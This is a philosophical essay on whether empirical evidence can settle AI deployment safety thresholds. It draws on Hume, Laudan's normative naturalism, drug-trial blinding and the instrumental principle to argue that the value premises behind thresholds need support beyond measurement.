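# Whether Empirical Evidence Can Settle Safety Thresholds for AI Deployment

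## What is a safety threshold, and what would it take to settle one?

A safety threshold for an artificial intelligence system is a limit set in advance. A system that crosses it cannot be deployed or needs further safeguards. Deployment means making the system available for use, whether to the public, to selected customers, or only to the developer's own staff. The practice of setting these thresholds is new. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI developers signed voluntary commitments to publish safety frameworks that include them, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count twelve companies that published or updated such a framework during 2025. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that nobody has yet published a single authoritative set of thresholds that everyone accepts.

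Whether more testing will bring agreement on safety thresholds depends on what kind of thing a threshold is. Setting one looks like a technical task in which engineers measure what a system can do, analysts estimate the damage that could follow, and the results determine the right limit.

### Risk, capability and compute

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses this definition, and Article 3 of the EU AI Act combines the same two quantities. Each quantity can be expressed as a number (a 2% chance, 500 deaths), a range, or a word such as "unlikely" or "severe". Numbers can be multiplied, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths and a 1-in-10 chance of ten deaths both come to one expected death. Many people would still not treat the two as equal, and a regulator can allow for that by setting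 a separate maximum likelihood for each level of severity. Koessler and colleagues find that regulators mostly do this, at least when the harm is death.

A risk threshold states the limit directly in these terms. In a template from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Aviation has had numerical limits of this kind for decades. With AI, it is difficult to tell whether a system has crossed the limit, because there are few past incidents to count and the estimates rest largely on modelling and expert judgement. Someone also has to decide what X and Y should be.

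A capability threshold describes something the system can do. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Testing for that capability is much easier than estimating how many people would die as a result, which is why most company frameworks rely on capability thresholds. But capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. The risk also depends on how many people want to make such a pathogen, their skill, their access to the system and the state of public defences, all of which can change while the capability stays the same.

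Compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of calculation used to train a model, are even less direct. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers can measure this figure exactly and forecast it before training begins, but it is a crude guide because a small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, never to decide whether to release them.

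Capability is the easiest quantity to measure but the least closely connected with harm, while risk matters most and is the hardest to estimate. Koessler and colleagues propose first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then tracing how a capability could lead to harm, and setting the capability threshold where the estimated risk would exceed the acceptable level. While risk estimates remain unreliable, they want the result to inform where the threshold is set but not dictate it. Bengio and colleagues observe that company frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk threshold. Even so, a developer that sets a capability threshold accepts some level of risk. If it sets the threshold at clear instructions for making a pathogen, for example, it accepts whatever risk comes with a system that falls just short of giving them.

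Risk managers in other industries already separate risk analysis from risk evaluation. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe analysis as estimating likelihood and severity, and evaluation as comparing that estimate with criteria chosen beforehand. Evidence clearly belongs in the analysis, but it is much less clear that it can also supply the criteria.

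### From "is" to "ought"

The philosopher David Hume described the general form of this difficulty in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He complained that writers on morals begin with statements about what is the case and then, without warning, switch to statements about what ought to be the case. An "ought" expresses a new relation, and Hume thought writers should explain how it follows from what came before. Later philosophers turned this complaint into a rule, often called Hume's law, that purely factual premises never entail a moral conclusion. Scholars still disagree about whether Hume himself meant anything so strict.

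Suppose someone argues that a company ought not to release an AI system because doing so would raise the chance of a biological attack over the next year by 0.01 percentage points. Another person could accept that estimate and reject the conclusion without contradicting herself. The argument also needs the premise that nobody ought to raise the chance of such an attack by that much for the benefits of this release. This is a value premise, a claim about which ends count, how much they count, or how to trade them off, where an end is whatever a rule is meant to achieve or protect. Measuring the increase in risk more precisely would not supply that premise.

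Some philosophers doubt that facts and obligations are so cleanly separated. John Searle argued that the ordinary fact that Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars implies that Jones ought to pay him. The developers who signed at Seoul also made promises. If Searle is right, they ought to set thresholds and keep to them, but their promise doesn't determine where the thresholds should be. Alasdair MacIntyre argued that we can conclude a watch is bad from the facts that it keeps terrible time and is too heavy to carry about. This inference works because everybody knows what a watch is for. A general-purpose AI system has no such single purpose, and people want it for very different things.

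Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy also distinguishes two kinds of "ought" by whether they depend on a person's purposes. A hypothetical imperative applies to a person only if she has a certain purpose. For example, "If you want to be in Leeds by nine, take the early train" no longer applies to her if she stops wanting to be in Leeds. A categorical imperative applies to her whatever her purposes are.

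Arguments about AI use both categorical and hypothetical rules. "Never release a system that could help to kill thousands of people, whatever you stand to gain" is categorical. "If you want to keep the added chance of a biological attack below 1 in 100,000 a year, do not release a system that gives clear instructions for making a pathogen" is hypothetical, and contains the factual claim that withholding such systems is what keeps the chance below that level. Evidence can bear on that claim. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan proposed reading the rules of scientific method this way, as advice about means to ends, and we can try reading thresholds the same way.

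Company frameworks contain many if-then commitments, which may be either hypothetical or categorical in Kant's sense. For example, a developer may commit to adding safeguards if a model can give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon. The condition here is a fact about the model, whereas the condition of a hypothetical imperative is an end that somebody has. The commitment is therefore hypothetical only if the developer would consider itself released from it once it stopped caring about biological attacks.

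### Three things "settle" can mean

A person who believes that evidence can settle a threshold might have any of these claims in mind.

- Evidence alone yields the threshold. Given enough facts about a system's effects, the right limit follows, with no premise about what matters.
- Evidence yields the threshold once somebody grants an end. Tell the analysts what the limit is supposed to protect, and how far, and they can work out where it has to lie.
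- Evidence also establishes the end. Facts of some kind, perhaps about what people choose or perhaps about morality itself, show what the limit should protect and how far.

Anyone who accepts Hume's law has to deny that evidence alone yields a threshold. She can still hold that evidence can settle a threshold once an end is granted, because the end supplies the value that the facts lack, and she can hold this while doubting that any amount of evidence could establish the end itself. Someone who believes in moral facts that are open to investigation may think that evidence can establish the end too, and therefore that enquiry can settle the whole matter.

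It is easy to present evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another. Suppose a developer reports that its new model scored below the company's own threshold and concludes that the science shows the model to be safe enough. The tests may well have shown that the model scored below the threshold, but they did not examine whether the threshold was in the right place.

The more exactly somebody states a goal, the more analysts can do with it. "Safety" gives them almost nothing to work with. "Prevent biological attacks", read strictly, would rule out any system that added even a tiny chance of an attack, and most people who say it do not mean that. "Keep the added chance below 1 in 100,000 a year" is exact enough for analysts to model the routes to harm and look for the capability at which the estimate passes the limit. But that goal already includes the most disputable number in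 the analysis, the limit itself, which somebody had to choose.

### Two reviewers, one estimate

Suppose a company has built a system that helps chemists design drugs. Analysts estimate that releasing it would add 1 in 10,000 to the chance that a biological attack kills 10,000 people in the next year, which comes to one additional expected death. Two reviewers accept the estimate, but one recommends release and the other recommends against it. What could they be disagreeing about?

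Perhaps the two reviewers disagree about other facts. An estimate of risk leaves out how many lives the new drugs would save, what further safeguards would cost, and whether a rival is about to release a similar system. If the first reviewer expects the drugs to save fifty people in the year and the second expects them to save nobody, their disagreement is empirical, and better evidence could end it.

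The two reviewers may want different amounts of proof. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is a central estimate, and the analysts might give a range around it from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, or from a tenth of an expected death to ten. The first reviewer would act on the central estimate, while the second wants the upper end to come down before the system is released. Both read the figures correctly, but they disagree about whether it would be worse to hold back an acceptable system or release an unacceptable one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to keep a safety margin for such uncertainty, for example in case the tests missed some of the model's capabilities or users find a way around the safeguards. Developers still have to decide how wide to make this margin, and Ziosi and colleagues report that they often leave it out.

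Or they may agree on all of that and weigh the harm differently. The first reviewer thinks a set of new medicines is worth one expected death. The second thinks that 10,000 deaths in a single attack are worse than the same number scattered over many years and places, or objects that the people who would die are not the people who would get the medicines. Koessler and colleagues count judgements such as how much to value a human life or the interests of future generations among the main difficulties in setting any risk threshold.

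The reviewers must also choose a baseline, because they are estimating marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to some starting point, rather than total risk. Suppose the yearly chance of such an attack was 10 in 10,000 before any AI system could help with one. The first reviewer compares each new system with the world on the day of its release, and each time finds an added risk of 1 in 10,000, which seems small. After ten such releases, the chance has doubled to 20 in 10,000. The second reviewer compares every system with the world before AI could help, and would have stopped the releases well before that point. Ziosi and colleagues find that real developers use a variety of baselines, including human performance, earlier states of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. Evidence can show how much risk a system adds to each of these, but it is harder to see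 how it could show which baseline should be used to decide on a release.

The second reviewer might think the benefits of the release justify its risks and still vote against it, because the company shouldn't be the one to decide. Much of the risk would fall on people outside the company who were never asked. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set risk thresholds for roughly this reason, since companies have weaker incentives to set limits that suit society when the harm falls on others. In aviation, a public authority rather than the manufacturer already sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no established mechanism for anyone to validate, before release, an AI developer's decision to accept a risk.

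## How can a rule be restated as a claim about means and ends?

Rules are usually phrased as commands, and a command such as "Shut the door" is neither true nor false. If the rules of scientific method are commands too, it is hard to see what would count as evidence for one. Laudan addressed this problem in a 1987 paper on the prospects for what he called normative naturalism, and he defended his solution in further papers up to 1990. He thought that a rule of method leaves its end unstated, and that stating the end shows that the rule depends on a factual claim, which evidence can support or count against.

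### Stating the end

Laudan's standard example is Karl Popper's rule to avoid ad hoc hypotheses, which are assumptions that people add to a theory only to rescue it from a result that does not fit. For instance, eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Metals get heavier when they burn, so some chemists proposed that phlogiston has negative weight, though they had no other reason to believe this. Popper wanted theories to be risky, meaning that they rule out things that might well happen, and a theory whose defenders patch it after every failure rules out very little.

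As Popper states it, the rule seems to bind every scientist, whatever she is after. Freedman (2006), in *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism*, describes Laudan's view as a claim that this surface is misleading. The rule looks like a categorical imperative, but its hidden structure is closer to that of a hypothetical one. Written out, it applies to people who want very risky theories, and it advises them to avoid ad hoc hypotheses. Laudan gives every rule of method the same treatment:

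- The rule as people usually state it: one ought to do x.
- The rule with its end restored: if one's goal is y, one ought to do x.
- The means-end claim that the rule depends on: doing x does in fact promote y.

The means-end claim is contingent, meaning it could have been false. In *Science and Values* (1984), Laudan had already argued that before accepting a rule, we must ask whether following it in our universe brings us closer to what we want than following some other rule would. We cannot answer that question by reasoning alone.

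The words "rather than some other rule" matter. Sankey (1996), in *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism*, points out that a rule recommends the best available way to reach an end, so the evidence for it has to compare it with the alternatives. Hookway gives an example in *Naturalism and Rationality*. You want to know the temperature of the liquid in a flask, and a thermometer lies within reach. Suppose you test it and find that it reads 94 °C in water you know to be at 100 °C. If there is an accurate thermometer in the next room, you ought to fetch that one. If the only alternative is to dip a finger in, you ought to use the bad thermometer, even though its accuracy is the same in both cases.

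Hookway also complains that Laudan is unclear about how the rule relates to the factual claim. Laudan sometimes writes as if the rule were simply a statement about means and ends. Elsewhere he suggests, more weakly, that anyone who asserts the rule is committed to the means-end claim, and that the rule is only as well supported as that claim. The weaker version is enough to make rules testable. If scientists who add ad hoc hypotheses turned out to produce theories just as risky as everyone else's, Popper's rule would lose its support, whether or not the "ought" in it also needs support of its own.

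### Quine's engineers

The comparison with engineering comes from the American philosopher W. V. Quine. In 1969 he had proposed that the theory of knowledge should become part of psychology and study how people get from sensory stimulation to beliefs about the world. Philosophers such as Jaegwon Kim have objected that this changes the subject, because psychologists can describe how people form beliefs, but philosophers of knowledge also want to know which beliefs are justified.

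In a reply to the philosopher Morton White, published in 1986, Quine kept the normative part of epistemology and called it "a branch of engineering". Engineers use scientific findings to achieve a goal, and a person seeking the truth, or at least good predictions, can do the same. She can use statistics to avoid the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a run of bad luck makes a win more likely next time, and experimental psychology to guard against optical illusions. Quine added that this does not involve questions of ultimate value, as morals does. Once the goal has been stated, what one ought to do becomes a matter of description.

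*Epistemology as Engineering?* (2006) examines how far this comparison goes. Civil engineers use physics, geology, meteorology and economics to judge which concrete is good and which winds a bridge ought to withstand, so people can derive evaluations and prescriptions from scientific theories. But these judgements depend on the engineers' goal, since a good bridge for pedestrians is not a good bridge for cars. Engineers are also badly placed to say whether a goal is worth having in itself. It may be true that people who want to get the most out of dinner should eat with friends, and that people who want to get the most out of heroin should take it with friends. Most of us think only the first is advice worth following, and no further fact about the effects of company explains why. The paper distinguishes seven versions of the complaint that science cannot be normative, and concludes that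 the engineering comparison by itself answers the four simplest.

Laudan shared Quine's general idea but looked for his evidence in the history of science. According to Sankey (2020), in *Laudan, Intuition and Normative Naturalism*, Laudan had instead wanted in 1977 to test theories of method against a short list of historical episodes that scientifically educated people find clearly rational or clearly irrational. By 1986 he had given this up. People do not always share these intuitions, and even when they do, rival theories of method may fit all the same episodes. Worse, if a theory's only support is that it matches our intuitions, we can hardly use it to correct them.

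Laudan also came to think that he had been wrong to ask whether past scientists were rational. A seventeenth-century scientist may have acted rationally, given her aims and beliefs, while using a method that does not work. After 1987 he instead asked whether past scientists' methods had produced the results they were supposed to produce. On this approach, the history of science is a long series of trials whose results anyone can look up.

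### What the proposal was for

Laudan wanted rules that give advice and can also turn out to be wrong. Popper had treated his own rules as conventions, like the rules of a game. Conventions can guide people, but it is hard to show that one set is worse than another. A purely descriptive study may record accurately what scientists do without showing what they should do. A means-end claim can turn out to be wrong, and it also guides anyone who has the end in question.

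The philosopher John Worrall thought that Laudan's approach gave up too much. If every rule of method is open to revision, Worrall argued, we can only say that science has progressed by the standards we happen to accept now. Laudan replied that keeping the standards fixed would not help, because even if scientists had followed the same rules since science began, that would not justify the rules. We need a reason to think that some methods are better than others, and evidence about means and ends can provide one even when the methods change.

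Laudan's argument seems right when the aims stay the same. A hospital that changes how it sterilises instruments can show progress by counting infections, without a timeless rule of sterilisation, because it wanted fewer infections both before and after the change. When the aims change too, comparing methods is no longer enough, so Laudan needed a separate account of how people can criticise aims.

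### R1

One difficulty with testing rules of method is that the test itself relies on such rules. Suppose historians want to know whether avoiding ad hoc hypotheses leads to riskier theories. They need rules for deciding how many cases to look at, how to choose them, and what counts as success. If they must first test those rules, they will need further rules to do that, and so on without end.

Laudan's solution was to name one principle, R1, that everybody could take for granted. It concerns cognitive ends, which are things people want from enquiry, such as accurate predictions. In slightly simplified form, R1 is that if one kind of action has consistently promoted certain cognitive ends in the past, and rival actions have failed to, we should assume that people who take the first kind of action in future are more likely to reach those ends than people who take the rival actions.

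Laudan gave two reasons for starting with R1. First, philosophers of science who agree on little else, including Popper's followers and his opponents, arguably all accept it, so they can use it as neutral ground. Second, R1 seems to be a sound rule for learning from experience. He wrote that if it is not sound, "no general rule is".

Cíntora (2003), in *¿Puede el naturalismo normativo evitar presupuestos a priori o intuitivos?*, thinks Laudan has not stopped the regress. Laudan claimed to do without intuitions, but his only support for R1 seems to be that it strikes us as obvious, and an opponent could say the same about some other starting point. Sankey grants that a determined sceptic can go on asking for reasons, since even universal agreement among philosophers would not prove R1 true, but he thinks Laudan can decline to answer. Working scientists learn from experience without first justifying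 the practice, and a theory of method regarded as part of science need not justify it first either.

Cíntora's objection matters little to anyone who wants to use Laudan's proposal. Someone who doubts that past performance is any guide to the future will be no more persuaded by a crash test or a drug trial than by a methodological rule. People who argue about what test results show have already accepted something like R1.

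A more practical limitation of R1 is that it covers only easy cases, where one method has consistently worked and its rivals have failed. If the first method instead succeeded in 70 cases out of 100 and the second in 60, or if people used the first mainly on easier problems, R1 as Laudan worded it does not settle which method to prefer, and the historians will need some statistics. R1 also cannot be applied to a method that nobody has tried, because there is no record to consult.

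R1 mentions only cognitive ends, but the reasoning behind it does not depend on that restriction. Laudan said he found the principle in our ordinary convictions about how to appraise policies and strategies. A town council reasons the same way when it compares two ways of preventing floods. It therefore makes sense to try his analysis on rules outside science, with ends such as reducing deaths.

### A worked example: blinding in drug trials

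Researchers who test a new drug often follow the rule that neither the patients nor their doctors should know who is getting the drug and who is getting a dummy pill. A trial that follows this rule is called double-blind.

The rule does not state its end, which is to find out how much the drug itself does. Patients who believe they are taking a powerful new painkiller may report less pain for that reason alone, and doctors who share the belief may care for them differently or record their progress more generously. With its end included, the rule becomes "If you want to measure the drug's own effect, apart from the effect of people's beliefs about it, you ought to run the trial double-blind." The means-end claim is that double-blind trials measure this effect more accurately than open trials, in which everybody knows who is getting which treatment.

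Comparing blinded and open trials of a real drug isn't enough to test this, because if the open trials report larger benefits, we still need to know which result is closer to the truth. One way to avoid this problem is to use a pill that does nothing. In a series of such trials, two groups of patients with back pain would all take the same inert pill. In the open trials, one group and its doctors would believe the pill was a new painkiller, while the other group and its doctors would believe it was a dummy. In the blinded trials, nobody would know which group was supposed to be getting the painkiller. Since the pill has no effect of its own, any trial that reported a difference between the groups would be wrong.

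By the usual statistical standard, chance alone will produce such a mistake in about 5 trials out of 100. Suppose 6 of 100 blinded trials and 35 of 100 open trials report a difference. That would be strong evidence for the means-end claim, and by R1 the researchers should expect blinding to keep serving them better. If the open trials had also produced only 5 or 6 mistakes, the claim would have failed the test, and these researchers would no longer have a reason to spend money and effort on blinding.

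Now suppose the researchers repeat the exercise with a different disease and count deaths, which expectations influence less easily than reports of pain. This time the blinded and open trials both make about 5 mistakes in 100. The researchers should narrow the rule rather than reject it, recommending blinding for trials that measure pain and leaving the question open for trials that count deaths.

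Some scholars of medical evidence have argued for limits of this kind. Howick (2008), in *Against A Priori Judgements of Bad Methodology*, accepts the usual reason for blinding but denies that a double-blind trial is always superior. If a treatment works extremely well, patients and doctors will soon guess who is getting it, and the trial will not stay blind. So if we decide in advance that only double-blind trials provide the best evidence, the most effective treatments can never be supported by the best evidence. Howick's doctoral thesis, *Philosophical essentials in evidence-based medicine* (2008), adds that some treatments with very strong support, such as tracheotomies and rabies vaccines, have never been tested in any randomised trial. Some clinical researchers have reached a similar view, including Anand, Norrie and colleagues (2020) in *Why blinded trials are not always best*.

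Laudan thought people should treat rules of method this way, adopting them for a reason, finding out where the reason holds, and adjusting them. But the choice between a blinded and an open trial also depends on what the researchers want to know. A health service may care less about the drug's own effect than about how patients will fare when doctors prescribe it as usual. Those patients will know what they are taking, and their expectations will be part of the treatment, so an open trial may well be better. The health service can accept every result from the trials of inert pills and still decline to follow the rule, because it has a different end.

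### Rules that are true by definition

Laudan's analysis requires the means-end claim to be one that evidence could refute. The philosopher Matthias Kaiser challenged this in 1991, arguing that rules of method may be analytic. An analytic statement is true because of what its words mean. For example, nobody needs a survey to confirm that every widow has been married.

A rule restated as a claim about means and ends can be true by definition, in which case no evidence could count against it. Popper's rule against ad hoc hypotheses is an example. Suppose we define a risky theory as one that rules out many possible observations, and an ad hoc hypothesis as one that reduces the number of observations a theory rules out. Then avoiding ad hoc hypotheses keeps theories risky by definition, and no episode in the history of science could show otherwise. A rule about blinding can be restated in the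 same way. "If you want patients not to know which pill they are taking, do not let them find out" is true whatever drug trials show.

Schmaus (1996), in *The Empirical Character of Methodological Rules*, replies that even if philosophers can show such rules to be analytic in principle, people's warrant for them in practice will be empirical. He builds on Laudan's defence that rules of method depend on assumptions about the world.

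Blinding shows how a rule could be true by the meanings of its words and still depend on evidence. We could write the assumptions into the rule: if you want to measure the drug's own effect, and if patients' beliefs change the pain they report, and if keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets the drug removes that influence, and if nothing else removes it as effectively, then a double-blind trial is your best choice. With enough conditions of this kind, the conclusion follows from the meanings of the words. But the empirical questions are now in the "if" clauses, so a researcher planning a trial still needs evidence about whether those conditions hold before she can use the rule.

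I think Schmaus's argument is stronger than Kaiser's, at least where people have stated the end independently of the means. Kaiser's objection is still a useful warning, because it is easy to make a rule look well supported by defining its end to fit the rule. A company does this if it defines "safe" as "below our threshold".

### Whose concerns give a rule its force

Another objection is that some rules of method are not hypothetical. Doppelt (1990) criticises Laudan's reading of the rules in *The Naturalist Conception of Methodological Standards in Science*. According to Resnik's *Are Methodological Rules Hypothetical Imperatives?*, Doppelt holds that certain basic standards of science cannot be understood as hypothetical. Resnik finds neither Laudan's nor Doppelt's account satisfactory.

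A drug company might want only a result that helps sell its painkiller, and not care how well the drug works. On Laudan's reading, the rule about blinding does not apply to this company, because it lacks the end that the rule serves. Many people would say that the company ought to run a blinded trial anyway. That sounds like a categorical demand, but it could also be a hypothetical one based on someone else's end, because patients and their doctors want to know whether the painkiller works and have good reason to insist on a trial that can show this.

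Schmaus argues that Laudan's naturalism becomes normative only if we treat both the methods and the cognitive goals as means to practical concerns. For example, blinding leads to a more accurate estimate of what a drug does, which matters because doctors will use the estimate to decide what to prescribe, and patients will be in more or less pain as a result. Without that practical concern, nobody would have a reason to follow the rule. There may be a best method for counting the grains of sand on a beach, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to count them.

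Schmaus concludes that this kind of naturalism yields only rules for particular contexts, not general principles of method. That would be a loss for Laudan, who hoped to assess rules that apply across the sciences. It matters less to people who set limits on particular products, because they need a rule for the case in front of them. They have more trouble with conflicting practical concerns. Scientists in one field may largely agree that they want accurate predictions, but the company that sells the painkiller, the health service that pays for it and the patients who take it want different things from the same trial.

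## Does the restated rule still need an "ought" that evidence cannot supply?

The philosopher John Broome imagines a man who knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through an open window. The man intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) uses this case against Hume, who thought an action could be unreasonable only if it rested on a false belief. The man has no false beliefs, but he still acts unreasonably because he intends to live and doesn't do what he knows is necessary to survive.

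The same thing can happen with one of Laudan's restated rules. Suppose experiments have shown beyond doubt that only a double-blind trial will measure a new painkiller's own effect. A researcher accepts this, intends to measure that effect, and runs an open trial anyway. More experiments would not help, because she already accepts what the existing ones show. If she ought to have blinded her trial, the evidence alone does not explain why.

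### The missing step

Written out, the reasoning she failed to follow is short:

1. I intend to achieve E.
2. M is necessary for E.
3. So I ought to do M.

The first line is a fact about the researcher, and the second is the means-end claim. Evidence can support both. The third line contains an "ought" that appears in neither. This is the gap Hume complained about, though this "ought" concerns good sense rather than morals. To close it we need a norm, roughly "take the necessary means to your ends", which philosophers call the instrumental principle.

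The instrumental principle covers only necessary means. A woman who intends to go to Alaska and knows that a flight would get her there can sensibly refuse to fly if she plans to go by sea. Many safety measures are also sufficient but not necessary. A developer that wants to keep the chance of a biological attack below some limit might withhold its system, offer it only to vetted laboratories, or release it widely with filters on its answers. If all of these would work, the principle requires only that the developer choose one. Laudan's comparisons between rival rules could show which measure keeps the chance lowest. But if the developer also cares about its income, or about patients who need new drugs, the measure that is best for one end may be worst for another.

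### Two readings of the principle

"If you intend E, you ought to do M" is ambiguous. The "ought" may apply only to doing M, or it may apply to the whole conditional. Philosophers describe this as a difference in scope. If M is in fact necessary for E, and O stands for "it ought to be the case that", the two readings are:

- **Narrow:** E → O(M). If you intend E, then you ought to do M.
- **Wide:** O(E → M). You ought to see to it that, if you intend E, you do M. You can comply by doing M or by giving up E.

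This difference hardly matters when the end is good. But suppose a company intends to release its new AI system before its rival does, whatever the consequences. The rival will release in three weeks, and testing whether the company's system could help someone make a pathogen takes six. The company can be first only if it skips the tests, and nobody disputes the timetable.

On the narrow reading, the company ought to skip the tests just because it intends to win, which is hard to believe. Philosophers call this problem bootstrapping, because the intention seems to justify itself. *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* gives a simpler case. If you want to poison your wealthy aunt, you ought to use cyanide. You do want to poison her, so it seems to follow that you ought to give her cyanide, but plainly you ought not to.

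On the wide reading, the company ought either to skip the tests or to stop insisting on being first. This does not imply that the company ought to skip the tests, because O(M) does not follow from O(E → M) and the fact that the company intends E. *Normative requirements* (Broome, 1999) defends a view of this kind. In its terms, the company's intention "normatively requires" it to skip the tests, which is different from giving it a reason to skip them.

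The company could try to reach a verdict by adding O(E), the claim that it ought to be first, but that is a value premise, and nothing in the timetable supports it.

Someone might instead keep the narrow reading and apply it only to ends that people ought to have. Rippon's *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* objects that this cannot explain what is rational about reasoning well towards bad ends. A poisoner who chooses a poison that works has reasoned better than one who forgets to bring any, even though neither should be planning a murder. The wide reading can explain this difference, so the more defensible version of the instrumental principle is that one ought either to take the necessary means to one's ends or to give up the ends.

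### What proof of the means-end claim changes

More precisely, the principle is about what a person believes is necessary, so she can also comply by changing that belief. The company could persuade itself that a two-day test is as good as a six-week one, then test the system and still be first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes the objection that the wide reading seems to treat all the ways of complying as equally good, even though dropping an inconvenient belief looks less rational than dropping the end or taking the means.

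If the company has good evidence that only the six-week test will do, it shouldn't believe otherwise, even if the instrumental principle permits it to. But after the means-end claim is proved, the company still has to choose between being first and doing the test, and the proof doesn't favour either.

Another objection concerns ends that a person cannot give up. Suppose the company's manager is so obsessed with beating the rival that she can't drop the aim. She can then comply with the wide requirement only by skipping the tests, so the obligation to skip them seems to return. Michael Bratman replies that we have a reason to keep our intentions consistent because doing so is part of governing ourselves. If the manager can't revise her aim, she isn't governing herself in this matter, and the reason no longer applies. John Brunero answers that she may not know she is stuck and may deliberate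 carefully before she decides, which looks like self-government.

We could also reject a principle the objection relies on, that if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever is necessary for it. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's example of Professor Procrastinate is a reason to doubt this. He ought to review a book, which requires accepting the invitation, but if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review. So perhaps he ought to decline. Similarly, a company might have a duty to release a medical system and monitor it for misuse. But if it will probably let the monitoring lapse, perhaps it ought not to release the system.

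Benjamin Kiesewetter warns against accepting this conclusion too quickly. If Procrastinate ought to write the review and also ought to decline the invitation, he has two obligations that he cannot both meet. Whoever is right, evidence about how the company is likely to behave matters even if everyone agrees that the end is good.

### Can evidence support the principle itself?

Sankey thinks that R1, Laudan's rule for learning from past successes, supplies the missing "ought". He writes that once evidence shows that a method is the most reliable means to some aim, it follows deductively from R1 that one ought to use that method to achieve the aim. But R1 as Laudan worded it seems too weak for this, because it yields only a prediction about which method will work. The researcher who ran an open trial can accept that prediction even though she failed to act on it.

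If we tested the instrumental principle by comparing people who follow it with people who do not, we would learn only that those who fail to take the necessary means never reach their ends, which we already know from the meaning of "necessary". If we then advised people to follow the principle because they want to reach their ends, we would be relying on the principle itself.

Lewis Carroll described a similar difficulty in logic in 1895. In his dialogue, a Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles adds the premise that if the first premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too and still refuses the conclusion. More premises won't help, because the Tortoise does not apply the rule of inference.

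Some philosophers have applied this to action. Suppose a woman never takes the means to her ends, and we persuade her to adopt the further end of being instrumentally rational. She won't take the means to that end either. Peter Railton concludes that the instrumental principle cannot be just another end that a person happens to have. James Dreier goes further and argues that we could not give any reasons to a person who refused to reason from ends to means. He may be right, but it does not follow that all our reasons are instrumental.

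Kant thought hypothetical imperatives needed no special discussion, because whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means, so far as reason guides her. But Jean Hampton later argued that a hypothetical "ought" is no easier to fit into a scientific picture of the world than a categorical one.

Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, accepts that rationality requires people to intend what they believe is necessary for their ends, but finds no satisfactory argument that this gives them a reason to do so. He rejects the suggestion that being rational helps people achieve some of what they ought to achieve.

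Kolodny (2005), in *Why be rational?*, argues that there are no reasons to comply with rational requirements in general. He thinks the pressure we feel to comply comes from our beliefs about other reasons. Suppose the company's manager intends to be first but hasn't yet cancelled the tests. She feels she must cancel them because she believes there is good reason to be first. If that belief is false, she may have no reason to cancel them, however strongly she feels the pressure.

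Korsgaard gives the principle more authority in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008, first published in 1997). She argues that willing an end, unlike wishing for it, commits you to bringing it about, so if you don't take the means you fail to live up to your own commitment. She also argues that a person who always gave in to fear or idleness would have no will of her own. Critics reply that people sometimes pursue ends in which they see nothing good, and that a single lapse does not threaten anyone's ability to act.

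Korsgaard also concludes that nothing can require us to take the means to our ends unless we are required to have some ends. This would be more serious for Laudan. If she is right, hypothetical imperatives cannot stand alone, and he cannot explain all the norms of science by turning them into hypothetical ones.

These arguments defeat the version of Laudan's view on which a rule is just a statement about means and ends. The man on the windowsill believes the statement, which is true, but he still does something he ought not to do. The arguments do not defeat the weaker view that a rule is no better supported than its means-end claim, because that view allows the "ought" to need other support as well. Even if Korsgaard is right that some ends are required, a further argument would be needed to show that a particular limit on risk is one of them.

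In practice, people on both sides of a dispute about releasing an AI system rely on the instrumental principle. One side wants the new medicines and the other wants to prevent attacks, and both expect people to act on what they know about how to achieve these goals. The principle isn't an empirical finding, but the two sides don't disagree about it.

### Is all rationality instrumental?

Harvey Siegel, a critic of Laudan since 1990, argues in *Instrumental Rationality and Naturalized Philosophy of Science* (1996) that scientific rationality involves more than reasoning about means and ends, and that Laudan's case for normative naturalism therefore fails. He separately objected to Laudan's treatment of aims that nobody can achieve.

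A purely instrumental account, on which all reasons depend on what people want, might leave out some reasons for belief. Suppose tests give strong evidence that a company's system can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The managers would rather not know, and a false belief would suit all their purposes. Most of us would say the evidence still gives them a reason to believe the system can do this. On the instrumental account, they would have no such reason.

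Hypothetical rules also seem to need reasons of this kind. "If you want E, do M" is good advice only if there are good grounds for thinking M leads to E. Test results may provide those grounds, but whether they do does not depend on what anybody wants.

Laudan's 1990 paper "Aim-less Epistemology?" replied to Siegel's earlier criticism and rejected the idea of a non-instrumental kind of rationality. On his account, "believe what the evidence supports" is another rule with an unstated end, and it applies to people who want beliefs they can rely on. That will usually include the managers, because they need accurate beliefs for other things they want, such as staying out of court.

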